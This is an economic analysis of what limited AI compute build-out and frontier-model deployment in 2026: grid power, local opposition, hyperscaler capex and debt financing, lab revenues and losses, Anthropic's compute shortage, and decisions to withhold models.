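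In April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large users to connect more than 410 gigawatts of demand, almost five times the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the requested capacity. Most of these requests will not lead to a connection, because developers often apply in several places or before they have land and customers. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts as phantom demand, which leaves roughly 50 gigawatts of more serious data-centre projects. Speculative applications slowed after Texas began to require proof of control over the site, a $100,000 study fee and consent to power cuts when the grid is short of electricity.

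Those who expect power to be less of a problem point out that developers can pay to get round the queue. Meta is paying to build and run a power plant for its Louisiana site, and Oracle is supplying batteries to support its load in Michigan. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas. The extra cost is small compared with what the chips earn. At New Carlisle's density and a rent of $1.95 per H100e-hour, a gigawatt of chips earns about $11 billion a year. If on-site power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, it would add about $440 million a year, or about two weeks' rent.

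Data centres could use some of the existing grid sooner if their demand were flexible. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that 50 gigawatts would be nearly 5% of US generating capacity, which implies a total of more than 1,000 gigawatts. By IDCA's figures, the country uses only about 490 gigawatts on average. Not all of the difference is usable, since solar panels produce nothing at night and plants need maintenance. But a data centre that can stop work or switch to batteries during peaks needs less new generation. Stopping for 1% of the year would cost a one-gigawatt site about $110 million in rent, compared with $11 billion for opening a year late.

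These methods work best for companies that prepared early. On-site plants need turbines or fuel cells as well as gas, and flexible demand does not help where the local lines are already full. Electricity looks unlikely to stop construction over the next two years, because most new sites will use equipment that developers have already ordered. It would limit a sudden, unplanned expansion much more.

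### Running models wherever there is power

Deployment is easier to spread across sites than training. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, which is easiest on one large campus. After training, each copy can run on its own group of chips without exchanging anything with copies elsewhere, so a lab can run the finished model at dozens of smaller sites.

Developers can build data centres where power is available, because distance from the user hardly matters. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel from Paris to Texas and back, while a model may work on a request for seconds or hours. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that processing could take longer than communication even if the data centre were on the Moon. Suitable places include the US Midwest and South, which tend to have more gas and simpler regulation.

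A 50-megawatt site is too small to train a frontier model but could be very useful for running one. With New Carlisle's computing capacity per megawatt, it would hold 32,000 H100e, enough for 480,000 AI workers at the earlier central estimate of 15 per H100e. If the local grid ran short on a hot day, the lab could send new work to another region with spare chips.

Spreading inference across many sites has drawbacks. For example, an agent in the middle of a long task should stay near its stored context, and each extra site gives thieves another place to steal the model. Training is becoming easier to spread out too, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. But the largest training runs may need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, according to Epoch AI and EPRI, and the chips still need fast links.

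### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and opponents of data centres won 40 of them (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Higher electricity bills and pollution were common grievances (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

Cancellations had been rising before the vote. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of US projects that developers cancelled in the first nine months of the year after sustained local opposition. Half of that came in the third quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a lower count for the same quarter from another research firm, Relae, of $64 billion across 16 projects. Local governments stopped 11 of those projects, and developers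 withdrew the other five.

Converting dollars into gigawatts requires a guess about what the announced sums include. If they cover the full cost, including chips, as the New Carlisle estimate does, Heatmap's $260 billion represents about 8 gigawatts. If they leave out the chips, and everything else is a third of the full cost, it represents about 24. Only around 60% of projects disclose their cost. If the others are similar in size, the range rises to between 14 and 40 gigawatts. The upper end is about as much as the world is expected to build in 2027.

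The ballot measures probably affect less capacity. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities* notes that the places that adopted them were small and rural. If each of the 40 communities would otherwise have gained a $4 billion project, the average in Relae's count, those projects would total 5 to 15 gigawatts, but many of the communities would probably have gained none.

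Most of this capacity would not have opened soon anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition usually stops proposals that have no equipment on order and no grid agreement, and they had expected those proposals to open in 2028 or later. Developers also move projects to places with less opposition. If they eventually built three quarters of the 14 to 40 gigawatts elsewhere, the permanent loss would be about 4 to 10 gigawatts.

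However, SemiAnalysis made that argument in June, when state moratoria had little practical effect. Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide ban, and builders planned less than 5 megawatts there. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, pausing environmental permits for new hyperscale sites for up to a year. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected investment at $10 billion, or 0.3 to 1 gigawatt by the same conversion.

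Texas matters far more because it has three Stargate sites with 4.4 gigawatts of planned capacity. By October, Heatmap reported that a state-level moratorium had stalled projects there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a pause until the legislature could pass restrictions. Moratoria usually block new permits and leave existing construction alone, so even a strict one in Texas would mainly reduce capacity from 2028 onwards. A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats want, would have a larger effect because developers could no longer move to another state.

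### Whether the shortage will move back to chips

Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and logic chips could replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Large data centres are quicker to build than chip plants, so their builders can respond to high demand sooner. By contrast, Jefferies wrote in June 2026 that forecasts of chip production implied more gigawatts than builders could deliver.

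The earlier estimates of chip supply give a rough way to compare them. The AI chips sold in 2025 need about 11 gigawatts. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, the chips sold in 2027 will need

11 × (2.5 ÷ 1.4)² ≈ 35 GW

If builders add 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, there won't be enough chips to fill it, but if they add only 25, some chips will have no data centre to run in. The comparison is less clear if the forecasts include power for cooling, because the chips could then need between 39 and 60 gigawatts. Ordinary computing will also use some of the new capacity.

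The difference between the forecasts matters less for deployment than it seems to. If all 25 gigawatts went to AI chips, the world's stock would still grow from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 112 million at the end of 2027, compared with 137 million if there were enough data centres for every chip. At the trend rate of growth, this shortfall is a delay of two to three months. If builders added only 25 gigawatts again in 2028, the delay would grow to more than seven months.

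## Whether investors can and will pay for it

Data-centre capacity at New Carlisle cost about $32 billion per gigawatt, including chips. Forecasters expect builders to add 25 to 50 gigawatts in 2027, which would cost $0.8 to $1.6 trillion at that price if all of it held AI chips. Someone has to pay most of this before the chips earn anything. Until 2026 the hyperscalers could cover their share with cash from their existing businesses, but now they also need outside investors.

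### How large the spending is

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Oracle plans to spend another $90 to $95 billion in the financial year ending in May 2027, according to 龙玥's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), an account of its September earnings call. Together, the five companies plan to spend a little over $800 billion a year, or about 2.5% of US output (roughly $32 trillion) and 0.7% of world output (roughly $120 trillion). These shares somewhat overstate spending on AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capex in the third quarter.

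Spending will rise again in 2027. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending should rise from about $200 billion to $300 billion, and Amazon has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach a combined $1 trillion, while *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王馨霖, 2026) cites an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion. These totals would be 3% to 4% of US output and up to 1% of the world's.

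### Capex overtakes operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs. Subtracting capex gives free cash flow, which a company can save or return to shareholders. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the five hyperscalers' quarterly filings since the release of GPT-4. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier could move the date by about a quarter in either direction.

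Capex overtook operating cash flow on schedule. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, puts the five companies' combined capex for January to September at $556.9 billion and their operating cash flow at $542.9 billion. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. The third-quarter figures below come from Ehsan, Fitzgerald, 王 and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Oracle's quarter ended in August, and Amazon's capex includes some leased equipment.

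| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| All five | $233 billion | −$31.5 billion |

Since the nine-month deficit was $14 billion, the five companies must have had a surplus of about $17.5 billion in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's trends for individual companies were less accurate. On those trends, Alphabet's free cash flow would have turned negative in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year, but both were negative by September 2026. Alphabet would have had a deficit even without the $5.2 billion EU fine it had to pay.

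A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. Amazon (2026) had a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, yet reported its highest operating margin ever. Microsoft had the money to spend more than it did, but cut its capex forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

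The difficulty is how fast the gap grows when capex rises so much faster than cash flow. If both of Epoch AI's trends continued from the 2026 figures, the first nine months of each year would look like this:

| January to September | Capex | Operating cash flow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $557 billion | $543 billion | $14 billion |
| 2027 | $947 billion | $668 billion | $279 billion |
| 2028 | $1,609 billion | $821 billion | $788 billion |

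The hyperscalers could probably raise the $279 billion needed for 2027, which is less than 4% of the combined market value of Alphabet and Microsoft alone (about $7.3 trillion at the end of October). Raising the 2028 amount every year would be much harder, and the rating agency S&P does not expect the companies to need it. According to 王, S&P forecasts negative free cash flow for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery by 2029.

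### How the hyperscalers fill the gap

The five companies first freed up cash by cutting back on purchases of their own shares. They spent $13.6 billion on these buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. That saved $68 billion, but they can't make another cut that large because only $13.6 billion is left to cut.

The five companies are also borrowing. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculates that new debt covered 9% of their capex in their 2024 financial years and 32% in the year to mid-2026. Their total debt is now about $700 billion. Four of them still owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, so they have room to borrow more. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first US dollar issue since 2017.

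Alphabet also turned to shareholders in June, arranging to raise $84.75 billion by selling shares. This was the largest such sale by a listed company, although about $40 billion of it mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards. Alphabet's share price fell by more than 12% when it reported its third-quarter results. Meta's fell 7% after its report, which Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, takes as a sign that investors are becoming more sceptical of data-centre spending. A lower share price means that raising the same amount dilutes existing owners more, but it does not prevent a company from selling shares. Even after the fall, Alphabet could raise another $85 billion by issuing about 2.5% more shares.

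Under a lease, a developer pays for a data centre, usually with money from private lenders, and the hyperscaler promises to rent it for many years. FactSet puts the five companies' commitments under leases that have not yet begun at about $820 billion, none of which appears as debt on their balance sheets. Oracle's commitments are almost three times its planned capex for the year. Leasing lets a company expand without paying up front, but the company still owes rent if demand is lower than expected.

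### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Frontier labs lack the hyperscalers' profits and long record with lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic nevertheless secured nearly $50 billion of debt financing for chips and data centres. When Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Lenders committed much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

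To finance the chips, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, Blackstone and several banks agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. The company uses the money to buy more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and the lenders have a claim on the machines if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, so they never lend much before the hardware that secures the loan is delivered.

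The debt has three tranches, or classes of lender with different rights:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield + 1 percentage point | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs and earns more when labs use more of them, so it has a reason to share the risk. It puts up no money unless Anthropic defaults. It can then take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines, and cover any remaining shortfall for the A1 and A2 lenders. Its liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

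Lenders were willing to advance money against future lease payments because a lease fixes the size and date of each one, and insurers and private-credit funds want predictable income. The lenders still had to judge whether a young company would keep paying for five years, and what used TPUs would sell for if it did not. Broadcom's promise made both questions much less important for 87% of the debt.

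Broadcom's backstop doesn't cover the B lenders, so their 8.5% is the best evidence of what investors thought of Anthropic itself. They get 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, but part of that compensates them for being repaid last. The backstop is therefore worth at most 2.75 points, as Epoch AI notes.

The difference also gives a rough idea of how likely these lenders thought Anthropic was to default. If they expected to lose everything in a default, an extra 2.75% a year would make up for a 2.75% annual chance of default, or about 13% over five years. If they expected to recover half their money, it would make up for a five-year chance of about 25%. Lenders also want a reward for taking risks, so their own estimates were probably lower.

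If lenders had supplied the whole sum at 8.5%, doing without Broadcom would have cost Anthropic surprisingly little. The annual payment that repays a debt in n years at interest rate i is

payment = debt × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ)

Repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes $8.2 billion a year at the deal's average interest rate of roughly 6%. At 8.5% it takes $8.8 billion, only 7% more, because most of each payment covers the cost of the chips rather than interest. But only $4.5 billion came from unprotected lenders, and the deal does not show that they would have lent the other $30 billion at 8.5%.

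The data centres have similar financing. Companies at five sites issued about $15.2 billion of debt to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, at $7.7 to $13.3 million per megawatt. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and provide space in them to Anthropic, and Google will cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, lenders lent $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Even with Google's support, that is two percentage points above the A2 rate, probably in part because construction might run late.

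Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That is fair for deals of this size, but repeating them many times would strain the backstops. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend the platform to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt and make Broadcom liable for up to $580 billion, minus whatever the labs had already repaid. Lenders might doubt that Broadcom could pay so much in a slump, when several labs could default at once. Expansion on that scale would need many more lenders willing to rely on the labs' own credit.

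### What the labs earn and what they owe

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron (2026) reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025, about $21 billion more than its revenue, which matches the loss TechSpot gives. Zitron puts the total loss at $38.5 billion, which probably includes items outside OpenAI's ordinary operations.

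OpenAI's revenue kept growing in 2026, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). That was about 50% more than in the second quarter, but the operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A later article, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), cites a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion. The $10.9 billion figure may leave out some costs. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

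Anthropic's loss looks far worse, but it is a poor measure of the company's ability to pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion from the company's filing to list on the stock market. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* explains that both figures cover the first half of 2026 and that most of the loss comes from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. Its operating cash flow was positive. In 2025 it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

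| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly revenue | $10 billion (third quarter) | $11.6 billion (second quarter) |
| Cash flow | −$45 billion expected in 2026 | Positive operating cash flow, first half of 2026 |
| Compute commitments | $750 billion through 2030 | $441 to $800 billion |

*OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) is the source for OpenAI's commitments. The low figure for Anthropic is from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and the high one is from Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026). Other accounts give $518 billion and $637 billion. The totals presumably count different contracts, but even the lowest is nearly ten times Anthropic's annualised second-quarter revenue.

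Whether the labs can afford these commitments depends on how fast they grow. If OpenAI has revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and its $750 billion in commitments falls due over the next four years, its revenue would have to grow about 80% a year for total sales over those four years to equal the compute bill, leaving nothing for salaries or other costs. That is slower than its recent growth, but few companies of that size have grown so fast for so long. Landymore reports that in October OpenAI gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

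### Why capital could become the binding constraint

Some of the demand for chips depends on money from the companies that sell them. PIMCO, a large bond investor, calls this circular financing and compares it with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent money to their customers. The loans made demand look more durable than it was, and when customers could not repay, the suppliers lost the sales and the money. Broadcom's backstop creates a similar risk. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could owe billions of dollars just as orders for its chips fell.

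Demand can still be real when the financing is circular. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in six months, and PIMCO itself considers the AI boom more disciplined and much easier to finance than the telecom boom was. The backstops are most worrying when a lab's revenue is far below what it has promised to pay, which is currently more true of OpenAI than of Anthropic.

A great deal of debt also depends on these two buyers. In July, S&P downgraded Oracle to BBB−, one step above speculative grade, partly because Oracle relies so heavily on a few customers. FactSet attributes Oracle's growing debt to its obligation to build capacity for OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe rent on leases that run for 15 to 19 years. The labs' customers have made no comparable promises, and Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*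 that they can leave at any time. This dependence on two buyers seems the most serious objection, because trouble at one lab could make lenders more cautious towards all the labs.

Chips may also lose value before their owners recover the cost. An H100e costs $50,000 and rents for about $17,000 a year, so an owner needs about three years of full use to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity and interest. FactSet expects the hyperscalers to spend $380 billion on processors and servers in 2026. Spreading that cost over six years would reduce annual profit by $63 billion, while spreading it over three would reduce it by $127 billion.

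So far, old chips have kept their value well. Oracle told investors in September that it had renewed or resold all the chip rentals that expired that quarter, at prices 20% higher, even though most of the chips were at least four years old. But a shortage makes any working chip valuable, and the shortage may be easing. In early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

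Those servers could also be a sign of over-ordering. Buyers who fear a shortage order early and sometimes ask for more than they need, as developers did with grid connections in Texas. PIMCO points out that the telecom bust happened even though internet traffic kept growing, because companies had built for demand that took much longer to arrive than they expected. Today's buyers would find it hard to stop quickly. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capex for 2026. Excess capacity would hurt its owners and their lenders, but a lab that had just trained a human-level model could rent it cheaply. Over-ordering is therefore a bigger threat to the next round of building than to deployment on the chips already bought.

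Higher interest rates would affect AI compute less than most infrastructure. If rates rose by three percentage points, the annual payment on Anthropic's chips would rise by about 8%, because the debt lasts only five years. For a data centre with twenty-year debt, an increase from 7.75% to 10.75% would raise the payment by 24%. Since chips account for most of the cost, the combined payment would rise by about 10%. Higher rates could reduce funding more by giving investors safer ways to earn a good return. Demand for AI-related bonds has already weakened somewhat. Buyers ordered 2.5 times as many bonds as Amazon offered in a recent $25 billion sale, compared with 3.2 times in March.

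### Whether the money would come in time

Most of these objections would matter less for a human-level model, because it could earn far more per chip than current models do. At $75 an hour, a professional costs about $150,000 a year. Suppose an AI worker does the same job for a tenth of that, or $15,000. At the central estimate of 15 AI workers per H100e, one H100e would bring in $225,000 a year, 13 times its rent. At one AI worker per H100e, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would bring in $15,000, less than its rent, so the lab would have to charge more.

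Much of this revenue could come from chips the lab already has. By the central estimate, Anthropic's inference chips in the third quarter of 2026 could have run about 18 million AI workers. At $15,000 a year each, those workers would bring in $270 billion a year, nearly six times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter. Anthropic could not find customers for all of them at once, but a tenth of them would still bring in $27 billion a year.

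Revenue can also grow faster than companies can build data centres. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026, while a large data centre takes up to two years to build. Lenders who release money in stages, as Anthropic's do, would see several months of sales before they had paid for most of a new site, so they would not have to rely on a forecast for long.

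Past lending suggests that some investors would act even sooner. The debt for Anthropic's programme was more than five times the company's annualised revenue at the time of the announcement. If lenders applied the same ratio to OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion and Anthropic's of $47 billion, they would provide about $530 billion. At New Carlisle's prices, that would buy over 10 million H100e, enough for about 160 million AI workers by the central estimate but only about 10 million if each worker needs one H100e.

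This calculation is probably generous, because the labs have already committed much of their future revenue to suppliers. But those commitments also mean that much of the capacity is already on order. OpenAI's commitments and the lowest count of Anthropic's total about $1.2 trillion. If the labs spent that evenly over four years at $17,000 per H100e per year, they could rent an average of 17 to 18 million H100e. By the central estimate, half of those chips could run about 130 million AI workers. If a human-level model arrived in the next few years, the labs could therefore run tens of millions of AI workers on capacity they have already agreed to pay for, as long as suppliers deliver it and lenders keep lending until the model exists.

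Lenders may stop lending if a human-level model takes longer than expected. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, less than half the cash it expects to use in 2026. High profits from human-level AI can't help a lab that runs out of money a year before it would have got there.

Investors also have to believe that the labs would keep enough of the gains. PIMCO points out that railway investors often lost money even though railways transformed the economy. If three labs released human-level models within months of one another, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running the chips. Customers would benefit most, and lenders would get their money back only if prices still covered the lease payments. Companies that own chips and power would be safer investments than any one lab, because every lab would need both.

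Makers of chips, memory and electrical transformers must commit earliest because their plants take years to build, and they would bear the loss if demand failed to appear. Labs and hyperscalers can reduce that risk by paying in advance, and some buyers, such as Alphabet, already commit to purchases years ahead.

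## What held back the deployment of frontier models in 2026

In 2026, chips were scarce, labs and the US government held some models back, and many firms were slow to benefit from the models they could buy. Labs that order chips years ahead have to predict demand, and Anthropic's prediction for 2026 was so far below actual demand that it couldn't serve everyone who wanted its models. Those models fell short of human level, but the year still gives some evidence about what slows deployment once a capable model exists.

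### The compute shortage

In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI. The main reason was Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February, and believe it would have added more if it had had more compute.

Amodei confirmed the problem at a developer conference in May. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year and got 80-fold, which he called "the reason we have had difficulties with compute". According to Fortune (2026), the 80-fold figure is first-quarter growth expressed as an annual rate, so it corresponds to a tripling in three months. At the planned rate, annualised revenue would have reached about $16 billion by the end of March. Anthropic therefore had to serve about twice the business it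 had prepared for, rather than eight times as much.

In late March, some heavy users of Anthropic's models hit their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic stretched its capacity. The company made sessions use up a subscriber's allowance faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. It had also lowered a default setting for how its model thinks, and it began steering users to Claude Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model. Paying customers also had outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). OpenAI had more compute, but it started closing its video generator Sora while use of its coding agent Codex was surging.

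Subscribers bore so much of this because they pay a flat fee, compute researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American. Someone who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same. A lab can respond by raising prices or limiting use, and Heim thought the labs preferred limits because everyone would keep some access.

Buying more capacity was difficult. SemiAnalysis asked every small cloud company it knew for a modest cluster of chips and found them all booked. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30%, even though some of the chips were almost two generations old.

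Anthropic got around this by renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. The contract runs until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and covers 300 megawatts. If the payment covered only Colossus 1's 300,000 H100e, the rent would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour, nearly three times what Anthropic paid on average in 2024. The true rate is lower if the payment also covers the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents.

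The deal worked quickly. Colossus 1 had about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Around the time of the announcement, six weeks after the complaints began, Anthropic ended the peak-hour reductions in Claude Code limits and substantially raised limits for developers using its Opus models, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. No new factory or data centre could have helped so soon. Anthropic kept buying from SpaceX, and Forlini puts the value of the deals it signed between May and October at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

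### How much the shortage slowed deployment

Amodei's remarks make it clear that the shortage affected customers, and Chiam and colleagues think it cost Anthropic sales, but neither gives an amount. A lost share of sales can be converted into a delay, however. Suppose Anthropic had to turn away a third of the business it could have won. It would then need to grow 1.5-fold to catch up, which takes

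months = 3 × ln 1.5 ÷ ln(growth per quarter)

That is a little over one month of growth at the first quarter's rate (a tripling) and about three months at the third quarter's rate (47%). The shortage was unpleasant for customers, but the company cannot have lost much time to it, because its revenue grew fivefold between December and May.

Anthropic could also have served more customers with the chips it had. Kahn reports that serving them cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second, so serving customers accounted for about 28% of the total. Shifting a third of the remaining compute to customers would have nearly doubled the capacity for serving them. Anthropic may count some inference, such as free use, under other headings, but the shortage resulted at least partly from a decision to protect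 research.

These figures also provide a check on the earlier estimate that one H100e can do the work of 15 people. At a rent of $13,140 a year, $2.4 billion pays for about 365,000 H100e over six months. If customers paid $60 per million output tokens, the rate implied by Apple's spending limit, Anthropic's revenue corresponds to this much work:

$16.3 billion ÷ $60 per million ≈ 270 trillion tokens, or 1.5 trillion a day

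1.5 trillion ÷ 2.7 million ≈ 560,000 AI workers

That is only 1.5 AI workers per H100e, a tenth of the central estimate. The result depends heavily on the average price per token, which many customers bring down by using cheaper models or getting more tokens from a subscription. At $12 per million tokens, the result would be nearly eight workers per H100e. But some of the revenue comes from models that cloud companies run on chips outside Anthropic's total, and excluding that revenue would lower the result.

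Both results are within Epoch AI's range, but they suggest that the central estimate is too high for the work customers bought in 2026. One likely reason is that long programming tasks cost more per token. At 1.5 AI workers per H100e, OpenAI's and Anthropic's inference chips could have run fewer than 5 million AI workers in 2026 instead of 45 million.

Labs must often pay for computing capacity before they know how much demand they will have, according to Axios, which helps explain why Anthropic had not bought more chips. Buying too little drives customers to competitors, and buying too much reduces profits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October, so by then it could easily pay for more. Capital had been a constraint earlier, when ordering enough chips for 80-fold growth would have looked reckless. By the time that growth came,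 other companies held most of the chips.

### Whether the shortage had eased by November

In the third quarter, Anthropic's spending on compute rose 77% from the previous quarter while its revenue rose 47%, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The company spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. Part of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which, according to its filing, "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts.

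Mowshowitz attributes the slower revenue growth mainly to competition. Users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, its Fable model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, chip supply was no longer the main limit on Anthropic's sales by the summer. But the company was still paying a premium for chips at short notice, so the shortage had not ended.

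Anthropic both tightened and loosened its usage limits. It had temporarily raised weekly limits for Claude Code by 50%, but from 14 September it replaced this with a permanent 25% increase. Reece (2026) called the change bad news because it cut what subscribers were used to by 17%. At the end of October, Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Their weekly allowance stayed the same, so they could do more work in a single afternoon but not over a week.

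GPU rental prices were mixed too. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the last week of November, the price of Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. Prices for the older H100 and H200 also rose. If a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the GB200, its price is roughly $3.80 per H100e-hour, more than twice the price of long contracts in August 2025. Short-term rentals usually cost more than long contracts, so only part of the difference reflects a rise in prices.

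The strongest sign that compute constraints were easing is the sudden oversupply described in The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, which arose in the weeks before the article was published. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) also reports that customers' paid token use rose 79% in a month while the average price per token fell 39%. Providers would have struggled to meet that demand without spare capacity, though customers may have switched to smaller models that need less of it.

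By late November, customers could probably get most of the AI work they were willing to pay for, at least from some provider. The severe phase had lasted weeks and the tight market more than half a year, both much shorter than the two to three years it takes to build a chip plant.

### Decisions not to release a model

In April, Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for securing their software, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The public waited about two months for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable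 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

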